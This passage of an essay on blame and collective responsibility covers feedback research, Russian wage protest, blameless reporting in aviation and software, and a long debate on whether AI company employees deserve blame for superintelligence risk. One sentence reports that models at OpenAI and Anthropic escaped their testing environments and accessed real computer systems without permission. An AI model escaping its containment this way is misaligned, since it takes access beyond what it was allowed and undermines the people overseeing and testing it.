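Gains were larger where professionals had more room to improve. They also seemed larger when the data concerned the individual rather than the team, when someone the doctor already knew supported the effort, and when the feedback came with a specific plan. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised Ivers and colleagues. These findings come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, so they are suggestive rather than proven. A friend who brings Mara one draft sentence fits these patterns better than a campaigner who sends every engineer in the industry the same monthly reminder.

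But a doctor who prescribes too many antibiotics usually agrees with the target she is missing, and nobody above her profits when she misses it. Mara's firm gains from the short leaflet, so a manager could reject the sentence however well Mara's friend had worded the suggestion.

### Blame and unpaid wages in Russia

None of this research concerns the people who suffer the harm. They may need to know whom to hold responsible before they can do anything about it. Debra Javeline's book *Protest and the Politics of Blame* describes how Russian employers fell behind with wages in the 1990s. At its peak, the crisis affected about 70% of the workforce, yet protest was rather limited. Employers, banks, regional governments and the president could all blame somebody else.

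*The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (Javeline, 2003) uses a 1998 national survey of 2,026 Russian adults. Those who attributed the crisis to specific culprits, or to specific people who could solve it, protested more than those who did not. Organisers' efforts to mobilise people made more difference among those with no clear target in mind. Javeline suggests that organisers can help such people partly by telling them who is to blame.

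A survey taken at one moment can't show whether blame or protest came first. People who join a protest may learn there whom to blame, and Javeline's data suggest that the influence runs both ways. The organisers of some large protests also named no culprit. Russia's trade unions held national demonstrations in 1997 and 1998 under slogans that called only for work and full payment of wages, though many demonstrators brought placards demanding the president's resignation.

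Javeline's "blame" is also broader than moral blame, because it includes identifying who could fix the problem. A worker who decides that the regional governor could release the money knows whom to press for it, without necessarily feeling resentment. Young would have welcomed that, since she wanted people to ask who has the power to change things. If the workers with damaged lungs learn that the chief executive could have postponed the launch, they know where to take their demands, whether or not they think he is wicked.

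The finding that naming a culprit helps people to organise is compatible with the finding that accusing someone's group makes them defensive. The Russian workers were trying to put pressure on other people, while Mara's friend is trying to persuade someone who contributed. A public campaign reaches both the people it hopes to organise and the people who contributed. A leaflet with the words "these engineers are poisoning you" might bring workers to a meeting and drive away the engineers who would have brought the test report.

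### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

Some hazardous industries have decided they learn more about danger if people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

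The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before storing a report, and they send out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

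The scheme shifts blame towards concealment, so people have more reason to fear hiding a mistake than making one. A pilot who strays from her altitude and reports it keeps her licence, while one who hides it and gets caught has no such protection.

Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment. The country's air traffic control company, Naviair, had been receiving about 15 reports a year, and in the first year of the new system it received 980. Flying is very unlikely to have become sixty times as dangerous, so the increase is good evidence that fear had kept people from reporting, though not that flying became safer.

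A rise in reported errors can mean that people are making more errors or that they are more willing to report them, and it is often hard to tell which. In the 1990s, the management researcher Amy Edmondson compared teams of nurses in eight hospital units. She expected better teams to make fewer drug errors, but the units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about their errors. Her explanation is plausible, but eight units is a very small sample.

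The death rate on American airlines has fallen enormously since 1976. Confidential reporting probably contributed, because engineers and trainers learned from it what to work on. But over the same period airlines also fitted equipment that warns crews about nearby mountains and aircraft, and trained crews to challenge their captains, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to reporting.

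### Error, risky habit and recklessness

A workplace that never disciplined anyone would lose the trust of careful staff and the public. Supporters of "just culture" therefore try to agree in advance which conduct deserves punishment. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised a version in American hospitals in which managers should console someone who makes an honest error, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who is reckless.

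Suppose that technicians at the solvent factory rely on a vapour alarm. One misreads the display at the end of a double shift. Another switches the alarm off every morning because it keeps going off for no reason, and everyone on his shift does the same. A third sees the vapour rising, knows that it is dangerous and switches the alarm off so that he can leave early. Under Marx's approach, managers would respond to each technician's choice, not to how much harm happened to follow. They would console the first, coach the second and discipline the third, even if only the second one's choice led to an injury.

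Investigators need a way to tell an understandable mistake from a culpable one. The psychologist James Reason recommended the substitution test, which he took from Neil Johnston, a pilot and safety researcher. The investigator imagines someone with similar training and experience in the person's place, with the same information and under the same pressure. If the substitute would probably have done the same thing, there is little point in blaming the individual, and the investigator should look at the conditions that led to the mistake.

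The substitution test is about whether an ordinary competent person could reasonably have been expected to choose differently. The replacement argument sounds similar, but it is about what would happen if Mara left. The test gives a hired killer no defence either, because Reason applied it only after asking whether the person meant to do harm or knowingly broke a workable safety rule.

Mara might still pass the test, since most engineers in her place would probably have written the same leaflet and no rule forbade it. That is a good reason to look at who approves leaflets and what they reward, but a weaker reason to conclude that she did nothing wrong, because the test uses ordinary behaviour as its standard. Fricker's schoolmaster would have passed it for as long as most teachers caned boys. If a whole trade tests solvents on rats for two weeks, each engineer passes, and the test can't identify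 the custom as a fault. It works better for slips and misjudgments than for choices people make knowingly.

### Reviews without blame in software

Software firms have borrowed these ideas for the reviews they hold after a service breaks down. John Allspaw, then an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in 2012. Engineers whose actions contributed to a failure give a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, and the firm promises not to punish them for it. Google's engineers later published similar advice, telling reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the best they could with the information they had.

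In January 2017 a tired engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other people's code, deleted the wrong database late at night. Customers lost about six hours of data. GitLab's published review didn't name the engineer. It turned out that the company's backups had been failing for some time, and the emails that should have warned staff had never arrived. If GitLab had simply dismissed the engineer, it might have thought the problem was solved, and the backups would still have been broken the next time someone made a mistake.

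The evidence that blameless reviews make software more reliable comes mainly from firms' own accounts and from surveys in which people rate both their workplace culture and its results. Well-run firms may be more likely to hold such reviews, and good management could explain the better results. There is still some reason to think the reviews help, because they depend on what the people involved are willing to say, and people who expect to be fired say less.

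### Who escapes

Patients are sometimes less safe when hospitals are too reluctant to blame staff. In 2009 the doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost complained that many hospital staff still failed to clean their hands between patients, after years of education and reminders. They argued that once a hospital has made hand cleaning easy, a doctor who keeps refusing should face a penalty, such as a week's suspension from treating patients. Treating every lapse as a fault in the system would protect people who had decided that the rule wasn't worth following.

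Managers can benefit even more. Organisations with a just culture ask whether the technician who switched off the alarm made an error, had a bad habit or was reckless, but they less often ask this about the director who wouldn't pay for a better alarm. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who writes about safety, thinks it matters less where an organisation draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour than who draws it. Engineers have little reason to trust a chief executive who set the launch date and also decides which of them were reckless.

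Reviewers can avoid this without returning to accusations. They can record which director cut the tests from ninety days to fourteen, when he did it and what he knew, before anyone considers whether he deserves blame. Starting from the assumption that everyone meant well helps people to speak about a deleted database, but a reviewer who finds an email ordering staff to conceal a test result should drop that assumption.

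Confidentiality also has a drawback for outsiders. A worker with damaged lungs may want to know who decided not to test the vapour properly, and she can't find out from a scheme that removes every name. Aviation partly addresses this by excluding accidents from the amnesty, so that protection is strongest for the near misses from which everyone can still learn.

Before the launch, the solvent is closer to a near miss than to an accident. The tester's warning didn't reach the manager, though fear wasn't the reason, and engineers at the other two firms couldn't see it either. An independent body that took confidential reports from all three firms might have noticed that each relied on similarly short tests. It could have warned the workshops without naming any engineer, but only if it was allowed to publish its findings.

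## The dispute over people who work for AI companies

Thousands of people have jobs that raise the same questions as Mara's. They work for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are competing to build increasingly capable AI. Some of these workers say publicly that this could kill everyone. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and that people might be unable to control. When critics ask why they carry on, they often answer that less careful companies would build it anyway.

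The case of people who work for AI companies is harder to judge than Mara's. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence is a serious threat at all, whereas nobody doubts that a vapour can damage people's lungs. Some people also join AI companies mainly to reduce the danger, while nobody joined the solvent firm to make solvents safer.

### A resignation, and two colleagues who stayed

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They jointly asked for something none of them could bring about alone, as the solvent engineers might ask for longer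 tests. Signing didn't commit anyone to stop work.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced, about a week apart, that models had escaped their testing environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he forfeited them.

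Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. If he is right, some of OpenAI's staff might plead ignorance, but Anthropic's staff would need to justify their work. These are sweeping claims about large companies, though, and he had spent much less time at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

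Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. He replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that he soon pointed readers to the company's risk report, in which the chance of present AI gaining such power is rated as low.

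Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff tend to worry more than junior staff do. In his view, commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors keep the companies going. He and Hubinger both stayed in their jobs. A critic who thinks the work is wrong for anyone who believes in a 10% risk would have to condemn Hubinger too, even though he is trying to reduce that risk.

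Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but the two men disagree about how much building AI carefully can achieve. Coxon thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". So paddo is too quick to conclude from Amodei's comment that the disagreement was never about the danger, only about who should control the technology.

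### Whether to stigmatise the staff

The argument about how to treat these employees is older than Coxon's resignation. In 2025 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about superintelligence, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people who think AI could kill everyone to say so plainly, because listeners take a warning less seriously if the speaker seems ashamed of it. As evidence, he reported that he and his co-author had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book on the subject, and five praised it strongly. His advice was about describing the danger rather than blaming people who work on AI, and he accepted that seeming arrogant can provoke a backlash.

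The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that this didn't go far enough. He wanted people to say that those working towards superintelligence are "reckless and evil and wrong" and that others should shun and punish them. He included people in safety jobs at these companies, whose work he regarded as largely public relations. His argument was roughly this:

1. People direct moral judgments at other people, not at abstractions such as runaway competition.
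2. A critic who says that an industry is endangering every child, but won't condemn anyone in it, seems not to believe what she is saying.
3. So critics who want the public to take the danger seriously must condemn the people who create it.

The second premise is partly true. Calhoun made a related point when she warned that a practice looks acceptable if we excuse everyone who takes part in it. But critics can show they are serious in other ways, such as giving up a job or campaigning for a law. A doctor can warn that an outbreak may kill thousands without calling the people spreading it evil, and she still seems sincere.

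Several people who shared Miller's fears objected to the word "evil". One suggested telling staff that their work is evil, but not that they are, because condemning the whole person makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Others preferred to say that people were "committing an atrocity", because that describes their actions without making a claim about their character. This resembles Anderson's distinction between saying that something is harmful and saying who is a bad person, though most people accused of an atrocity will still feel personally condemned.

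Miller answered that AI had kept advancing faster than safety research despite ten years of polite discussion between AI developers and safety experts. He also thought individuals were at fault because companies paid them so much that they ignored their own doubts.

High pay is a good reason to examine someone's arguments for staying. It also weakens the excuse that another good job would be hard to find, because a person with that salary and those skills can usually find one more easily than Mara could. But it doesn't show that anyone's reasons are insincere. Coxon gave up his shares, and Hubinger publicly said things his employer might have preferred he didn't say.

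### Negligence or an ordinary failing

In the discussion of Soares's post, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities (making models more powerful) wrote that most people at AI companies range from those of "unremarkable moral character", who tell themselves a vague story about doing good, to deeply principled people. The employee thought that working for a tobacco company shows worse character.

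Miller called this special pleading. He said tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. The employee replied that we can't judge people's character by multiplying deaths when those people don't share our beliefs about what their work will do. For example, people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century weren't unusually wicked, regardless of what happened later.

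This is a fair defence of an engineer who has considered the warnings and sincerely thinks they are mistaken, but not of someone who has avoided considering them. The employee accepted this and agreed that critics could reasonably accuse many staff of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, but thought that most people would fail in the same way by default.

Another participant objected that most people don't fail in this way, because most people don't work for AI companies. On this view, people clever enough to find powerful positions have a special duty to use them well. That can be true even if most people in such a job would look away. Their failing would be less surprising, just as Mara might pass the substitution test because most engineers would have written the same leaflet. But it still wouldn't be acceptable, because a job with so much influence requires more care than most.

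The same participant argued that people bear some responsibility for the effects of their work even if they don't foresee them. If you campaign for a politician who turns out to be corrupt, or work for a company that turns out to be a fraud, you should help repair the damage. These examples are convincing, but they don't show that the campaigner or the employee deserves blame. As Barry and Ferracioli pointed out, someone may have to bear a burden without being blameworthy.

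Staff who share Hubinger's beliefs cannot plead ignorance or honest disagreement, so they need to argue that their work makes things better, or at least no worse. The capabilities employee argued that the job reduced the risk on balance, but admitted to "around a 25% chance that this is a horrible mistake".

A critic could ask how much damage the employee would do by being wrong, as well as how likely that is, because both affect whether the employee should stay. Suppose the employee has a one in four chance of being wrong, and the work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one unit if the employee is right but raises it by two if the employee is wrong. On average, the work then lowers the risk by a quarter of a unit (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2). But if being wrong would raise the risk by four units, the work raises it by a quarter of a unit on average.

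### A worried philosopher takes the job

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation, where he wrote about how AI might escape human control. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document setting out how it should behave. In a long essay explaining the decision, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's future. He said that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence now.

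He joined Anthropic because he thought it probably does more good than harm. A leading AI company can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, share what it finds and support sensible regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision depended on it. He wrote that someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually strengthen whatever it is doing, but that a particular person's work may push in a better direction.

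He raised a serious objection to his own choice. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He gave this some weight but still thought the work was worth trying, and he expected to learn from seeing up close how a leading company develops AI. He had also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there. If he could no longer write as he wanted to in public, he would regard that as a strong reason to leave.

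A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company. The reader argued that someone who may have to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that there was a conflict of interest and said that refusing the shares would do a lot to remove it. But the money could support charities, his family and his own future projects. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

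Another Anthropic employee said that shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that friends, status and the fear of upsetting people influenced them more. A second reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. A third accepted that colleagues might bias staff more than money does, and concluded that staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their colleagues' influence. That seems right, because a stronger bias from colleagues wouldn't make the bias from money harmless.

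Owning shares may sometimes help a cautious employee persuade colleagues, because she can say that she would lose money too. But this only works inside the company. An outsider can't tell whether Carlsmith would have the same reasons for staying if he had no shares, and Carlsmith may not be able to tell either.

Carlsmith's explanation makes him easier to criticise fairly. He has answered the question that Westlund would have a critic ask, and he has said that if he decides joining was a mistake, he hopes to "simply admit that I messed up, and to leave". He also wrote that there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself. A reader asked him under what conditions it should. This is a good example of formative criticism, because the reader started from what Carlsmith already believes and asked him to make it definite.

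### If the work does more good than harm

Some people think AI companies' staff have little or nothing to apologise for. Amodei's case for Anthropic begins with the good that AI could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also argues that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian governments may control it. He thinks developers should slow down, but that stopping would be neither possible nor desirable.

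If Amodei is right that people can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level, a researcher who helps Anthropic build carefully is doing something useful, perhaps even admirable. Critics who call her reckless would be treating a disputed view about AI as something she knows to be true. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that people can reduce the risks this far without really arguing for it. The researcher can reasonably rely on experts about much of her work, but she can't reasonably rely on her employer's word alone that the risks can be made acceptable.

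Other people doubt the danger itself. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) calls the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 an absurd fantasy. If he is right, Coxon's former colleagues aren't gambling with everyone's lives. They might still deserve criticism, because Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm in other ways. Although he rejects Coxon's conclusion, Marcus defended him against people who had spread false claims about his career.

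Nobody can measure the chance of extinction, so Hubinger's figure is an opinion. So are the estimates in a 2022 survey cited by Nolan, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But the possible harm is so large that much lower estimates still matter. A one in a thousand chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent to 8 million expected deaths, about as many as tobacco causes in a year. To conclude that there is nothing to criticise, a person must think that extinction is extremely unlikely, not just unlikely, that the work doesn't make it more likely, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

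Participants in the discussion of Soares's post tried to compare AI's benefits with its risk. Somewhat under 1% of people die each year. If AI could prevent those deaths, and only people now alive mattered, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one percentage point. The participant who made this calculation thought it wrong to ignore future people, and counting them makes delay look much better.

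Even on the narrower view, a long delay might be justified. About 8% of the people alive today will die in the next ten years, so a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by roughly eight percentage points. One participant thought that a decade of careful work with less powerful AI could well do that. Someone who thinks the risk is only 2% would have to disagree, since no delay could lower it by eight points. The two might care equally about human life and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a researcher should speed up AI.

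### Whether it would help if one company stopped

Even if the danger is real, Anthropic's staff can argue that their company would achieve little by withdrawing, because its rivals would carry on. People discussing short posts by Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, disagreed with one another about this.

One said he had himself decided, about ten years earlier, to use his knowledge of machine learning for safety and not to make AI more powerful. He couldn't tell how much difference this had made, since his ideas for improving AI might have failed anyway. He also doubted that Anthropic would do much good by stopping alone.

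Another participant thought it plausible that stopping Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would delay superintelligence by five to ten years, because other developers mostly copy them. Getting one company to stop would then be valuable as a step towards stopping all three. A third participant argued that a handful of people make most of the breakthroughs. For example, AI might have developed quite differently if the researcher Alec Radford hadn't worked on the GPT models that led to ChatGPT.

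The replacement argument, that someone else would do the work anyway, is weakest for staff with scarce skills. It also overlooks what other people would learn from a company's decision to stop. One participant predicted that if Anthropic gave up a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, the public and its rivals' staff would take the danger far more seriously. That seems likely, though it is less clear whether they would act on it.

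The sharpest disagreement was about whether the effects should decide the matter at all. One participant said that building a "doomsday machine" is wrong in the way murder is. He argued that if several people are planning to kill Bob, it is still wrong to try to kill him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. His opponent compared the careful company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, adding one risk to reduce a greater one.

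The first participant replied that surgeons need their patients' consent, and nobody has asked for humanity's. This is a strong reply. Doctors may sometimes operate without consent if the patient is unconscious and would die before anyone could ask her, but voters and governments can still decide whether to accept the risk. The surgeon comparison would be much better if the company were doing all it could to let them decide.

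The murder comparison also has a weakness, because a murderer means to kill Bob, while AI companies don't mean to kill anyone and their staff may honestly believe they are making everybody safer. The opponent also pointed out that few people think a country must give up its nuclear weapons if others keep theirs, even though keeping them risks a catastrophe. An absolute rule against risky work would forbid some acts that reduce the total risk. But if the rule allows exceptions, every company in the race can claim to be one.

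### Whether insiders change anything

Staff who stay often say they can do more good inside a company than outside it. Amodei describes one way this can happen, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

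Even a junior engineer could have some influence this way, since explaining one decision can affect two companies. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of a policy he favours. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice as their reason mainly to please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. His deeper objection is that a leading company also makes others build superintelligence faster, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues that if the safest company's standards are still far too low, raising everyone to that level doesn't justify speeding up the race.

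Critics also look at how Anthropic responds to regulation. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill requiring safety measures from developers of the most advanced AI. An Anthropic representative objected that some definitions were too broad and that large fines for minor breaches could threaten smaller companies. The bill's author answered that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training. Samin's side took the episode as evidence that Anthropic doesn't use its position to promote good laws. It is some evidence, but a company can support regulation and still honestly object to one bill.

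In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and by November it had begun working with them. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also disclosed in November that it had delayed training a model. These steps show that a company in a race can accept some restraint, but not how much worried employees contributed to it.

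Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that chief executives should decide how fast to develop AI, however sincere they are. At the time, Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Carlsmith had already said he was wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when that would cripple its business. An employee who stays to influence such decisions should therefore ask whether she has ever changed one at great expense to the company.

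Coxon's resignation suggests that people who leave and people who stay may need each other. His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to the blogger paddo, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning. Paddo attributes the difference mainly to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. This is plausible, though public interest in AI had also grown. If Hubinger and Marks had resigned years earlier, the warning would have been harder to dismiss as a disgruntled employee's exaggeration, but they could not have confirmed it from inside.

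The attention Coxon's resignation received doesn't show that it had influence. Amodei published his plan for slowing down four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave other reasons for it, including the speed at which AI had begun to help build better AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to pause AI development, was already preparing a bill.

### Whether shame moves people or hardens them

Miller argued that almost every successful moral movement has relied on stigma. Campaigners stigmatised slavery and landmines, and he thought campaigners also helped to stop nuclear weapons spreading. He also argued that the police won't enforce a ban on building superintelligence unless they and the public think building it is shameful.

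Most of Miller's examples are of people stigmatising a practice or a weapon, so they are weaker evidence for shunning every employee of an industry. Another participant noted that campaigns against dangerous technologies have usually targeted companies and their leaders, rarely researchers, so nobody knows how well Miller's approach would work.

An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hoped to shame, replied that shaming wouldn't work on him. He said that he did the job because he took the risks seriously, and that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people who made them. Some participants thought he should try to understand why people who believed he was endangering the world might speak that way. They had a point, but his reaction fits the research by Howe and colleagues, in which people rejected criticism of their group more firmly when the critic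 showed no concern for them.

One researcher's reaction doesn't show how thousands of others would respond, and people don't always know what has influenced them. He might reject an insult in public and think about it later. A shaming campaign could have no effect on current staff but discourage students from applying. That might slow the companies down, or, if the students who stay away are the ones most worried about safety, it might leave the companies with recruits who worry less about it.

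The comparison with vegetarianism came up several times. Activists who call meat-eaters murderers seem to persuade few of them. But a participant pointed out that most people eat meat, whereas hardly anyone builds advanced AI. Members of the public could condemn AI researchers without condemning themselves. This makes stigma easier to spread but no more accurate, and it may tempt people to condemn a whole industry because they don't have to give anything up.

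### Four jobs in one company

Miller's proposal treats everyone in the industry alike. Given the conditions of blame, each person should probably be judged by what they know and can do. Under Young's guides, people in the industry would also have different amounts of responsibility for change.

| Job | What blame would have to establish | What a formative criticism might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | He could reduce the danger by slowing down or seeking a joint slowdown, and has no good reason for failing to | Publish the evidence that would make the company stop, and let outsiders judge whether it has arrived |
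| Capabilities researcher | Her work makes a catastrophe more likely on balance, and she knows this or has avoided finding out | Write down her conditions for leaving, and support a slowdown that binds every company |
| Safety researcher | His work does more to make dangerous products acceptable than to make them safe, and he should have realised this | Say publicly how far he agrees with his employer, and report unwelcome results |
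| Office staff | She did something wrong in particular, such as hiding a complaint, or simply taking part is wrong | Learn what the company is doing, and use her own role to protect people who raise concerns |

The chief executive is the easiest person to hold responsible, because he has the most power and usually the most to gain. But critics still need to answer his justification. If Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that the company makes everyone safer, they have to show that he is wrong and ought to know it, or that he has broken a duty that doesn't depend on results.

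A formative critic could start from Amodei's promise that if Anthropic concluded AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Amodei might say what would change his mind. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has explained why that is difficult. He would want to pause if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In a less certain case, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act or only make them laugh. Like Hindriks's prospect account, that question makes the duty to stop depend on how others are likely to respond. A company could still say in advance which signs would be enough by themselves to make it stop.

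The critic could also ask for a joint slowdown. Amodei supports one, but says that some agreements between companies face legal obstacles and would need the government's help. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. If all three mean it, none of them can keep saying that the others would refuse to slow down. A critic could ask each to state publicly what he would delay if the others did the same, and to support a law that would hold them to it.

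A capabilities researcher has less power but contributes more directly than most of her colleagues. Before blaming her, a critic would have to show that her work increases the danger, which depends on what she works on and who could replace her. If she thinks her work has a one in four chance of being a terrible mistake, the critic could ask what would raise that to one in two, and whether she would then leave. She could give her written answer to a friend outside the company, so that she can't quietly change it when her shares become more valuable. She may find it easier to support a slowdown covering every company than to resign alone, as the July letter suggests.

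Blaming a safety researcher is harder, because his job is to reduce danger. Miller charges that such people mainly make their employers look responsible. That could be true of a researcher whose tests never delay a product and who lets the company advertise them as proof that the product is safe, but it would be unfair to one who has found a serious flaw and persuaded managers to fix it. A critic could ask a researcher what his work has changed and whether he has told the public how worried he is. Hubinger and Marks had already made their worries public. The critic should be careful about asking for more disclosure than this, since a researcher who reveals confidential information might lose his job and his access to the models.

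The payroll clerk, the receptionist and the cook probably know less about AI and could hardly change how the company builds it. On Kutz's view they may still be taking part in a harmful project. But a company can replace most of them within weeks, and blaming them for the risk of human extinction seems absurd. Some office workers have more influence than their jobs suggest. A personnel officer who prepares agreements for departing staff could ask the lawyers to make sure the agreements don't stop researchers from warning the public about a danger. If the officer hid a researcher's complaint from the directors, a critic could blame her for that without first deciding whether anyone should work for an AI company.
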